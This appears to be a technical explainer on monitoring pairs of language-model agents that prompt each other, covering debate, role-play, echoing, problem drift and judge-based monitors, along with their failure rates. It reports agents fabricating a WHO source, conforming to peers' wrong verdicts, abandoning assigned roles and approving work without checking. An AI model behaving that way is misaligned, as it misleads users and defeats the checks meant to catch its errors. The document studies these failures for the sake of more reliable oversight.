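# Monitoring a self-prompting pair of AI agents so that their exchange reaches an accurate answer

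## What a self-prompting pair is and what its monitor must decide

In a self-prompting pair, two language-model agents take turns, and each agent's message becomes the other's next prompt, with no human in between. People set up such pairs hoping for a better answer than one model gives alone. One agent may draft while the other criticises, the two may defend rival answers, or one may direct while the other does the work. The answer sometimes improves, but the exchange can also stray from the task, go in circles, or end with both agents agreeing on a mistake. A monitor is the program or model that reads the exchange as it runs and decides what should happen next.

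### From one prompt to a loop

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the message. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. When the temperature is near zero, the same prompt produces nearly the same message every time. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the prompt must contain everything the model should take into account, including the task and the earlier messages.

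*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model: the loop that calls it, its tools, its stored context, and its safety controls. To make a pair, a harness sends the task to agent A, then puts A's message in agent B's prompt, where a user's words would normally go. It passes B's message back to A in the same way. Each message is a turn, and a round is one turn from each agent. The harness must also contain the rule for ending the exchange, because a model will answer any prompt it receives, even when little remains to say.

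The prompt usually grows with every round, but a model can read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate on 23 small and mid-sized open-weight models and found that long transcripts overflowed this window without warning. Debate had scored 1.8 points below independent sampling, and fixing the overflow alone brought it level.

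### Three arrangements

In role-play, an instructor agent breaks the task into steps and an assistant agent carries them out one at a time. The CAMEL framework of 2023 is the best-known early example, and ChatDev used role-play to develop software.

In a debate, both agents first answer the question independently. Each then reads the other's answer and keeps or revises its own. How they respond to each other depends a good deal on the wording of the instruction. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) includes a cooperative prompt to prefer consensus and concede points readily, and an adversarial prompt to look for hidden assumptions and treat premature consensus as a failure.

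The remaining arrangement pairs a writer with a critic. Suppose they must work out how long a pump moving 40 litres a minute takes to fill a tank of 3 cubic metres. The correct answer is 75 minutes, because a cubic metre holds 1,000 litres. The writer first states that 3 cubic metres are 300 litres, so the pump needs 7.5 minutes. The critic replies that the division is missing and that minutes and seconds would be clearer. In the third turn, the writer shows that 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 and gives the answer as 7 minutes 30 seconds. The critic approves. After four turns, or two rounds, the explanation is tidier but the answer is still wrong by a factor of ten.

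A debate might have gone better here, because the second agent would have worked out its own figure before seeing "300 litres". If it had reached the correct 75, the disagreement would have been obvious. But two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

### Origins, and what later work made of them

Two papers from the first half of 2023 gave the practice its usual form. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of ChatGPT answer a question, read one another's answers and respond again, mostly with three agents and two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%. On grade-school word problems it rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, compared with 81.0% for a majority vote. With only 100 problems per task, the error margins were about four points, roughly as large as the lead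 over voting. They also paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the two together 17. The paper's limitations include the main warning about the practice, which is that debates typically ended in a single answer that the models affirmed confidently whether or not it was correct.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model as both writer and critic. The model drafts, writes feedback on the draft, and rewrites with all earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or after four iterations. Across seven tasks the average gain was about 20 percentage points. On mathematics it was only between zero and 0.2 points, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own working was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was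 wrong, the gain on mathematics passed five points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues published the first serious rebuttal within months. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), they asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback, and accuracy fell. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on the grade-school problems after two rounds. They also traced part of Self-Refine's success to a weak first prompt. One task asks for a sentence that contains a list of given concepts. When they put the full requirements in the opening instruction, the first draft scored 81.8% and the refined version 75.1%. In their replication, debate did no better than voting over the same number of responses.

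Those results concern models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, but work from 2026 supports much of the criticism and adds to it. Ferreira and colleagues reran the debate protocol and found it 3 to 7 points better than a single agent wherever the task left room for improvement, but no better than voting on the same budget. When they varied the length of debate in teams of mixed models, average accuracy was 84.6% at one round and 87.2% at two, then stayed flat through five. This suggests that a pair that has not improved after its first real exchange is unlikely to improve later.

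Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, supplies the accounting that explains why the findings look so mixed. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before revision, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Two of Zhang's cases have the same repair rate, 35%. Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school problems, began with 17% of its answers right. It spoiled 19% of those but still gained 25.5 points because it had so many wrong answers to repair. Llama-3.1-70B began with 89% right on a reading test, spoiled only 5.4% of them, and lost 1.1 points. A model that starts at 90% needs a repair rate more than nine times its spoiling rate for revision to raise its accuracy. Zhang studied single models revising alone, but the identity holds for any round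 of a pair. It implies that the more accurate the agents are initially, the more weight a monitor should give to the risk that they discard right answers.

### Why the loop is fragile

A pair without tools can draw only on the text of the task, what its models learned in training, and some randomness from sampling. Further rounds don't add facts missing from these sources. *When Debate Helps* (2026) shows formally that a debate that only mixes existing proposals has no guarantee of beating a majority vote, and the gains it measured depended on the supply of correct proposals. The theory is still in dispute. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one proof that debate can beat the vote under certain conditions and another in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

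More work on the same information can still help where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this with Boolean satisfiability, a puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that make a formula true. The values are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On benchmarks of general reasoning and expert knowledge, it turned as many as 13.25% of answers from right to wrong.

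The other weakness is that an early error becomes part of the next prompt. In the tank example, the critic reads "3 cubic metres are 300 litres" as a premise, and a reply that builds on a premise is often more probable than one that rejects it. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how strongly models are influenced by the opinions they are shown. Seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then in three rounds where each saw the others' verdicts and reasoning. Unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one point, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts went toward the majority shown. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. When random labels replaced the real verdicts, most changes still went toward the labels shown.

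These exact figures may not apply to a pair, because a panel of seven exerts more social pressure than one partner and the cases that remained in the last round were the easier ones. One control result probably does apply. Unanimity rose about 80% as much when models judged the same code again without seeing their peers' judgments, so much of the apparent persuasion may come from judging the code a second time.

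Fresh information helps only if the agents use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept their wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a source that had the right answer. Over longer exchanges, agents also show problem drift, in which the answer gets worse as they move away from the task.

### Convergence, agreement and accuracy

The current answer is the one the pair would give if the exchange stopped now, and a well-built harness makes the agents write it in a fixed field each round. Convergence means that this answer has stopped changing. Agreement means that both agents endorse it. Accuracy means that it is correct by a standard outside the exchange. The tank problem can produce any of the following:

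| Case | Converged? | Agreed? | Accurate? | In the tank problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, agreed and right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both agents hold to 75 minutes |
| Stable, agreed and wrong | Yes | Yes | No | Both agents hold to 7.5 minutes |
| Stable, disputed and right | Yes | No | Yes | The writer keeps 75 minutes in the answer field; the critic keeps rejecting it |
| Changing, agreed and wrong | No | Yes | No | Both agents endorse 75, then 80 to allow for a slow start, then 90 |

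A monitor that reads only the exchange may be unable to tell "stable, agreed and right" from "stable, agreed and wrong". More rounds would not help, but an external check would, meaning a test whose result does not depend on either agent's opinion. Here, a single line of code that converts the units is enough. In the changing case, the pair held the right answer for a while and then abandoned it through further discussion, so a rule that always returns the last answer would miss it.

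Some designers end a debate when the agents agree. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that consensus accounts for 20.6% of the ways of settling a debate, and a judge's evaluation of the arguments for 13.4%.

### What the monitor reads and what it can do

Almost every monitoring scheme uses two tools, an embedding model and cosine similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity. This distance takes little compute to calculate at every turn and roughly measures how far the meaning has moved. But it can easily miss the most important changes, since changing 75 to 7.5 in a paragraph alters very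 little of its wording. The results also depend on the embedding model. When Ferreira and colleagues ranked teams of personas by diversity with two different embedding models, the rankings correlated at a median of only 0.29.

The other tool is a judge, a language model that scores or compares messages. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 this way and reported 68% to 82% correspondence with human preferences, depending on the task. A judge can detect that a reply ignores the question, which a distance cannot show directly. But a judge that reads only the exchange has no more facts than the agents, and it may miss the same errors. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues kept their main judges out of the debates and chose them from different model generations than the debaters.

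After each round, the monitor uses these readings to choose one of four actions. It can let the exchange continue, which makes sense while the answer is still improving or a real dispute is unresolved. It can intervene, for instance by restating the task, removing a bad premise or supplying the result of a calculation. It can stop the exchange and return an answer. Or it can hand the task to a human, which suits a dispute that no available check can settle, or a task where a wrong answer would do enough harm to justify a person's time.

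Software developers now face these choices daily. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) traces a term that spread in June 2026 for designing systems that prompt coding agents in the developer's place. Vendors had already added commands such as /loop, which reruns an agent, and /goal, which keeps it working until a stated condition holds. In many of these loops, a schedule or an event prompts a single agent, so they are not strictly self-prompting pairs. However, practitioners put the most stress on separating the "maker" from the "checker", the same division as between writer and critic. Their advice also covers stop conditions that a machine can test, spending limits, and defined points at which a human takes over.

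It is hard to tell how widely people follow this advice. Lulla and colleagues confirmed autonomous loops in 217 of 36,487 open-source repositories (0.59%), most of them automatic reviews of proposed code changes, but loops that run on a developer's own machine leave no trace in these repositories. They inspected 256 repositories closely and, with AI assistance, recorded a verifier in 76 and a spending or turn limit in 101. Practitioners report checkers that approve without checking, endless repair loops, and one loop that used roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours. They offer only anecdotes and self-reported numbers as evidence for the claimed benefits.

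## Fixing the task, the roles and the record before the exchange starts

A monitor can compare one round with the next only if the harness gives every round the same structure. If the agents reword the task, put their answers in the middle of paragraphs and swap roles halfway through, neither an embedding distance nor a judge has a stable baseline. So the designer has to fix the task wording, the roles, the message format, the log and the budget before the exchange starts.

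### The task and the first answers

The harness should store the task statement once and copy it verbatim into every prompt. An agent's paraphrase can drop a condition or change a number. If one agent summarises "3 cubic metres" as "a 300-litre tank", a partner that sees only the summary can't spot the mistake.

An exchange can go wrong before the first turn if rewriting the task changes the question. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had a separate model, the task specifier, make a person's rough idea concrete, and told it to be creative and imaginative. It turned "Develop a trading bot for the stock market" into a bot that monitors social media for comments about particular stocks and trades on their sentiment. This suited the goal of generating varied conversations, but someone who wants a right answer to their own question would have the agents working on a different one.

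The closest evidence on whether showing the text again helps concerns personas rather than tasks. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 14 rounds each, and judges rated how far each student's behaviour strayed from its starting level. Resending the full persona description verbatim cut the rate of drift by 35–38%, while a two-sentence reminder to remember the persona cut it by 22–27%. Sending the text only when the judges detected drift worked no better than a fixed schedule. The researchers call the advantage of the full text tentative, and well over half the drift remained with either method. Still, resending a verbatim copy on a schedule is a sensible default because it adds little overhead and needs no detector.

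Conversations that stray from the task also tend to be less accurate. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) examined 200 simulated conversations in which experts worked on logic puzzles. Accuracy was 53.0% in the 66 conversations with digressions and 72.4% in the rest. Harder puzzles may cause both digressions and mistakes, so the gap probably overstates how much digression reduces accuracy.

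Each agent should answer alone before the exchange starts. The harness calls each agent once with only the task and that agent's role, stores both answers, and then lets the agents see each other's work. This applies to a writer and critic too, so the critic solves the tank problem before it reads the draft. The monitor can use the stored answers to check whether the agents agreed at the start, and can return to them if later rounds make the answer worse. Over many tasks with known answers, the designer can also use them to count how often the exchange corrects a wrong answer and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

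### Role flipping in CAMEL

CAMEL's role-play used two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an "AI user" to give instructions and an "AI assistant" to carry them out. Li and colleagues combined 50 user roles with 50 assistant roles and used ten tasks for each combination, which made 25,000 conversations. They describe four ways these went wrong. Sometimes the assistant began to give instructions and the user followed them (role flipping). Sometimes the assistant just repeated its instruction. Sometimes it gave a reply like "I will do something" and then did nothing. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye endlessly, and a few of them remarked that they were stuck in a loop.

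Much of the role prompt addresses these faults. It includes the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" for the assistant. The assistant must open every reply with "Solution:", followed by something specific, and close with "Next request" to keep the work moving. The user may give only one instruction at a time, and sends a fixed end-of-task marker when it considers the task solved.

The harness ended a conversation under any of five conditions:

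- the user gave no instruction for three rounds;
- the assistant gave an instruction;
- the user sent the end-of-task marker;
- either agent reached the model's token limit;
- the conversation reached 40 messages, or 20 rounds.

A program can test all of these without understanding the conversation, largely because the openings are fixed. But the end-of-task marker records only the user agent's opinion that the work is done.

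In CAMEL, Li and colleagues advise that the assistant should not ask questions, because questions can make the two agents swap roles. Following this advice would be a mistake in a pair meant to reach an accurate answer. An assistant told to divide 300 litres by 40 should be able to ask where the 300 came from. A separate field for objections lets it ask without taking control of the conversation.

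CAMEL's reported success is also weak evidence that its answers are accurate. Human raters preferred its solutions to a single gpt-3.5-turbo answer in 76.3% of comparisons and preferred the single answer in 10.4%. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, and the raters judged which text was better without an answer key. CAMEL-AI's current documentation still offers the role-playing method, with guards against role flipping, infinite loops and vague responses.

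Das and colleagues later re-examined the CAMEL conversations to see when the flips happened. They rarely found one in the first six messages (three rounds). Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset. Some of that difference is bound to arise by chance, since a longer conversation has more messages in which a flip can occur, and a flip may itself lengthen a conversation. Flip rates also differed by up to tenfold between assigned occupations such as web developer and accountant.

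The choice of model can matter even more. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) ran 400 role-plays between a prison guard and a prisoner on each of five open-weight models. They counted a conversation as failed if an agent switched roles or spoke in its partner's turn. Command-r failed in 1.5% of conversations, Llama 3 in 13.25%, Orca 2 in 37%, Mixtral in 72.75% and Mistral in 90.5%. All five models are now old, but so wide a range under the same set of prompts is a good reason to run a small trial before committing to a pair.

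### Echoing

A flipped role in CAMEL is easy to find because the wrong label appears at the start of the message. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino et al., 2025) studies a subtler fault, in which an agent drops its assigned role and mirrors its partner while the conversation continues smoothly.

In the main experiments, a customer agent dealt with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had its own private instructions, tools and scoring rule. The hotel customer gained a point for every dollar it stayed below a limit of $150, while the hotel agent earned points for profit and extras. The researchers combined 22 customer set-ups, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with three seller set-ups, for a total of 66 configurations. They added a medical consultation as a fourth domain, with no money at stake, and collected over 2,500 conversations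 in all.

In some failures, an agent takes on the other party's role. A purchasing agent running OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort learned that the supplier had no details on a type of lithium cell, and replied with its own formal sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. In a car sale, the customer offered the dealer's own car at $35,000 with the extras included, and the dealer agreed.

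Echoing occurred in about 5% to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model. Across the three sales domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2–10%, while GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply purchasing to 58% in car sales. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, only slightly better than the 37.7% for models without reasoning, and the rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. An explicit instruction to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing slightly in some models and hardly at all in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the medical consultations, only a few models echoed, at rates between 2% and 30%.

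Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The paper seems to count turns per agent, which would put the onset in about the eighth round. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 began echoing earlier, around the third or fourth, but they seldom echoed at all. These figures and the CAMEL count favour short exchanges, particularly as accuracy in the debate experiments of Ferreira and colleagues did not improve after the second round.

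The most awkward finding for a monitor is that echoing did not stop the agents from finishing. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. A success measure based only on whether the deal went through would therefore have passed every case of echoing they found.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a pair of agents working on a question. A writer and a critic share a goal, so they may be closer to the doctor and patient than to the buyer and seller. Echoing there would probably mean that the critic stops looking for errors and starts polishing the draft. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that echoing comes partly from training, because models mostly learn to act as helpful service providers. If so, the critic needs closer monitoring than the writer, because its role is further from that habit.

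### Detecting an echo

The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge. Its prompt described both roles, listed their duties and gave examples of an agent using the other role's language, such as a customer writing "We look forward to welcoming you". After reading the whole conversation, the judge returned whether an agent had left its role, which agent it was, and the first message where it happened. The same design works for a writer and critic with different examples, such as the critic writing "I have tightened the second paragraph" when revising is the writer's job.

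Human reviewers agreed with this judge in 91.1% of cases and rejected about 13% of its flags. Changing the judge made a much bigger difference. On the same sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%. A designer can therefore compare two set-ups using the same judge, but shouldn't rely much on the absolute rate, or on a change in the rate that coincides with a new judge.

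### Why a structured reply might help

The remedy that worked best required each agent to fill in two fields in every reply, first a short description of its own role and then the message. The harness passed only the message to the partner. With this format, echoing fell to 9%.

That 9% isn't directly comparable with the 70% because it covers 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It excludes the Gemini 2.5 models, which included the worst offender, because they could not reliably combine tools with structured output.

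The role field plausibly helps because what a model has just written shapes what it writes next. When the reply begins with "customer's booking agent", those words sit right next to the message the model is about to write, whereas the original role prompt may be thousands of tokens back. The fixed format may also interrupt the polite service talk that draws an agent into its partner's role. The experiment introduced the role field and the format together, so their separate effects are unknown.

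A reminder can make confusion worse if it is put in the wrong place. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried an "identity refresh", which every few turns added a statement of the agent's identity to the end of its own last message in the history. The agent treated these statements as part of its writing style and began to produce them itself, where the partner could read them, and the confusion often got worse. Leins and colleagues avoided the problem by putting their reminder in a separate message that appeared in only one prompt, so the partner never saw it and it didn't stay in the transcript. A repeated task statement should be added the same way.

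Some role confusion may come from the harness. Pasting one shared transcript into both agents' prompts blurs which messages are an agent's own and which are its partner's. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) stored the history as a neutral list of who said what. Before each call, the harness relabelled every message as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the agent about to speak. They compared this with an ordinary labelled transcript on three models, in conversations of up to ten rounds. Persona drift fell on all three, and echoing disappeared in their human validation. Relabelling may not prevent echoing everywhere, because many agents in the sales experiments echoed even though they already had their own versions of the history.

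### One model or two

The main argument for a mixed pair is that its members are less likely to share a mistake, but same-model pairs can be easier to monitor because they can behave more uniformly. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations with all nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. When GPT-4o-mini talked to itself, conversations with the same persona had an average embedding distance of 0.09, compared with 0.34 when DeepSeek gave the replies. An alert for "unusual movement" tuned on the first pair would go off constantly on the second.

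Which model plays which role also matters. With GPT-4o-mini as the responding agent, conversations stayed tightly grouped whichever model played the client. A designer who swaps the two models' roles therefore needs new baselines.

Pairing different models doesn't by itself produce independent thinking. *What are you talking about*, the researchers' own 2026 summary of their study, describes a designer agent and a programmer agent that tried to build a Fibonacci game in C. The study used twelve combinations of seven open models, so at least five combinations paired different models, and the summary reports echo chambers instead of collaboration.

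What an agent is told about its partner can also change its answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models saw scripted peers' answers and one sentence about the group the peers belonged to. A meaningless group label changed the models' answers more than a real difference in architecture or the difference between humans and machines. Each test lasted one round and the peers never replied, so the effect over a long exchange is unknown. A simple precaution is to leave model names out of the prompts and refer to the other agent as "partner".

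For a question with a definite answer, two different models of roughly equal ability are probably the better starting point, provided both keep to their roles in a trial and can produce the required format. If no suitable second model is available, two copies of the same model can still divide the work, but the monitor should give their agreement less weight.

### The message and its claim list

The template below extends the two-field reply for a pair that must reach an accurate answer. The critic in the tank problem has filled it in.

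```
role:             critic; I test the writer's claims
claims:
  C1  the tank holds 3 cubic metres       source: task
  C2  1 cubic metre is 1,000 litres       source: memory
  C3  the tank holds 3,000 litres         source: calculation (C1, C2)
  C4  the pump moves 40 litres a minute   source: task
  C5  3,000 / 40 = 75                     source: calculation (C3, C4)
objections:       W2, "3 cubic metres are 300 litres", conflicts with C3
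current_answer:   75
unit:             minutes
endorses_partner: no
message:          The conversion in W2 is wrong by a factor of ten.
```

The role comes first and the answer comes after the claims because what a model writes early in a message affects what it writes later. A model that has to give its answer first commits to it before writing out any working, and may then produce claims to fit. The answer field takes a number in a stated unit, so that a program doesn't count a switch from "75 minutes" to "an hour and a quarter" as a change of answer. The field should also accept "undecided", because an agent that has to give a number may guess. If a message doesn't fit the template, the harness can ask for it once more and record the failure.

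Each claim is listed with its source, and the harness can check several kinds of source automatically. It can look up a "task" claim in the stored task statement and rerun a calculation. Claims marked "memory" come from what the model learned in training and are the first candidates for an external check. In the earlier failed exchange, the writer's "3 cubic metres are 300 litres" would have been listed as a memory claim on which the whole answer depended. The references between claims also make it easy to find circular arguments, in which a chain of support returns to its starting point.

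A list can also bring out things an agent knows but doesn't mention. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tested pairs of voice models on choices such as booking one of five rehearsal rooms. Each model privately held the reasons for ruling out two of the five, so neither could decide alone. On average the models disclosed only 39% of their reasons, and about half the pairs reached no decision within a minute. Free conversation evidently doesn't guarantee that agents share what they know, though text agents without a one-minute limit may well do better. If the harness prompts the agents for all relevant claims before the discussion starts, the gaps are at least visible.

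### The log and the budget

The log should hold the exact prompt for every call, the raw reply, the parsed fields, the model version, the settings and every intervention. The exact prompt is needed because an agent can fail when text is missing from its input, as when a long transcript overflows the context window. Speaker names in the log stay neutral, as in Luo and Laban's scheme, and the harness adds entries but never changes or deletes them. A later summary can serve as a prompt, but it should never replace the log.

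Cost grows faster than the conversation does. If every prompt contains *s* tokens of task and instructions plus all earlier messages, and each message has *m* tokens, then *n* turns require the models to read

*n* × *s* + *m* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 600 tokens of instructions and 500 per message, six turns come to 11,100 tokens. Forty turns, the CAMEL limit, come to 414,000. Li and colleagues set their limit for this reason. Repeating the task adds only to *s*, as long as the harness removes the old copy each time. Sending the current claim list and the last message in place of the full transcript would save much more, at the risk of losing an argument that never made it into the list.

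The budget should limit tokens, money and time, and set a hard cap on rounds. It must reserve part of the total for the judge and the external check, or the agents can use it all up on messages and leave the answer untested.

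## Measuring drift from the task

If the log records the current answer for every round, a designer can check whether an exchange is making the answer better or worse. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) called a decline over several rounds "problem drift" and measured it in thousands of debates. Their measure needs the correct answer, which isn't available in a live exchange, so a monitor has to use substitutes. So far, these are much less reliable.

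### The experiment

Three copies of one model debated each task for seven rounds. The main runs used Llama-3.1-70B, and the researchers repeated some of them with the smaller Qwen2-7B. Each agent played an expert suited to the task, such as a translator or a statistician. Once per round, it either agreed with the current solution or proposed a better one. The agents then voted, so every round ended with an answer the researchers could score. In a second version, the agents took turns editing a shared draft instead of voting.

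The ten datasets covered summaries, paraphrases, translations, reasoning puzzles, knowledge and ethics questions, and instructions from IFEval, which are written so that a program can check whether they were followed.

Some features of this set-up probably encouraged drift. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two rounds, so they spent most of the seven rounds revisiting a question they had already settled. The prompt told them to improve the current solution, although they could reply that they agreed with it. They also saw only the previous round and the answer it had produced, so by round 3 they could no longer see a good argument from round 1.

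### FOCUS, and a worked example

Let *s*ᵣ be the score of the current answer after round *r*, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). FOCUS is the change from the round before:

FOCUSᵣ = *s*ᵣ − *s*ᵣ₋₁

When these changes are added up from round 2 to round *n*, every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*s*₃ − *s*₂) + … + (*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₋₁) = *s*ₙ − *s*₁

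The sum is therefore the last score minus the first. A debate has drifted if the running sum falls below zero, and it has recovered if the sum later returns to zero or higher. Take an exchange that scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8:

| Round | Score | FOCUS | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |

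The answer drifted by 0.2 in round 3 and recovered in round 5. Comparing only the first and last answers would miss this. Summing the score changes from round 1 can also hide a loss. If the scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the changes sum to 0.1, even though the pair has moved away from its best answer. Starting the sum from the best round so far would show the drop of 0.3.

### How often answers got worse

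The table gives results for eight of the ten datasets, with Llama-3.1-70B and voting. A debate counts as drifting if it drifted at any point.

| Dataset | Task | Drifted | Of these, recovered | Ended worse than round 1 | Ended better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETPC | paraphrase | 88.6% | 19.8% | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| WMT19 | translation | 76.3% | 8.5% | 69.9% | 13.2% |
| XSum | one-sentence summary | 74.6% | 19.0% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
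| IFEval | following instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| WinoGrande | filling a gap in a sentence | 14.9% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 13.1% | 25.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| AQUA-RAT | algebra word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| StrategyQA | multi-step questions | 6.6% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

The highest recovery rate, 45.4%, came from ETHICS, a set of questions on everyday morality. On all ten datasets, more debates ended worse than ended better.

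The high drift figures for writing tasks need some discounting, because they count any fall, however small, in a score that measures how closely the text resembles a reference text. In one example, the agents changed "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" to "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". Most readers would call the two versions about equally good, but the change lowered the translation's score from 56.6 to 0 on BLEU, which is based on word sequences shared with the reference.

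On questions with a definite answer, drift is rarer but lowers the score more when it happens, because the score can only drop from 1 to 0. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 60.3% after round 1 to 55.7% after round 7 with voting, and from 59.7% to 57.5% with a shared draft. The largest loss came between the first two rounds.

### Newer models

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and some newer models spoil far fewer answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports 200 MMLU-Pro debates among copies of GPT-5.4-mini, in which accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.0%. The panels corrected ten wrong answers and spoiled one right answer. Twelve of the 14 changes in the majority answer came in the first round. Gemini 3 Flash also spoiled only 0.5% of answers. However, the researchers chose GPT-5.4-mini for this test because earlier probes suggested it would behave well.

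Accuracy in long debates may also level off instead of declining. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), it changed by half a point between rounds 6 and 11, while the agents generated about eight million tokens. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a similar plateau in simulated users, although it measured how far their behaviour moved from a reference model's, not whether answers were right.

Small models still lose accuracy when they debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on hard arithmetic fell from 27.7% to 18.3% in the second round of debate, then recovered only to 20.7%.

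One contrary result from Becker and colleagues seems better explained by a fault in reading or scoring the answers. With GPT-5-mini, 58.9% of MMLU-Pro debates ended worse than they began, but in the same table no debate stayed right for seven rounds, which is very unlikely for this model.

For a pair of capable models, extra rounds are probably more likely to waste money than to ruin the answer. With small models, extra rounds are likely to make the answer significantly less accurate.

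### What goes wrong in a drifting debate

Eight experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates, each covering the round where the score fell and the round before. They could mark several faults in one excerpt:

| Fault | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 60 |
| Low-quality feedback | 45 |
| Lack of clarity, including overanalysis | 43 |
| Departure from the task or its instructions | 35 |
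| Gaps in knowledge | 28 |
| Logical errors | 28 |
| Low-quality engagement with other agents | 25 |
| Linguistic errors | 23 |
| None of these | 29 |

Lack of progress can lower a score only if the agents change their answer. Becker and colleagues suggest that agents with nothing left to add start proposing small changes, some of which make the answer worse. But the experts read only debates that drifted, so we don't know how often the same faults occur in debates that go well.

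Most problem drift happens while the agents are still on topic. The experts found a departure from the task in only about a fifth of the excerpts. One question asked what share of children in China had been in a physical fight at school, and the agents had the correct answer, 19%. Then one agent cited a nonexistent World Health Organization report with a figure of 29%, another said the source was reliable, and all three switched to 29%.

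The claim list would identify that report as a claim from memory, but a monitor that only checks whether the agents are still discussing school fights would find nothing wrong.

### A judge that compares successive answers

The most direct substitute for FOCUS is a judge that reads the task, the previous answer and the current one, and decides which answer is better. If it prefers the earlier one, the monitor raises an alarm. Becker and colleagues built such a judge, DRIFTJudge, from the same model as the agents and tested it on MMLU-Pro:

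- Its specificity was 0.92, so it stayed silent in 92% of the comparisons without drift.
- Its recall was 0.57, so it caught 57% of the comparisons with drift.
- Its precision was 0.15, so only 15% of its alarms were right.

These figures imply how common drift was. If a share *p* of all comparisons contains drift, true alarms make up 0.57*p* of the total and false alarms 0.08(1 − *p*). Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

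0.57*p* / (0.57*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*)) = 0.15

This gives *p* ≈ 0.024. In 1,000 comparisons, the results would be:

| | Drift | No drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14 | 78 | 92 |
| No alarm | 10 | 898 | 908 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

A separate count in the paper supports the estimate. The score fell in an average of 0.14 rounds per MMLU-Pro debate. Seven rounds allow six comparisons between consecutive rounds, so the score fell in 2.3% of comparisons.

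DRIFTJudge was right in 91% of comparisons, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in about 98%. False alarms also accumulate. If they were independent, a debate without drift would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm over six comparisons.

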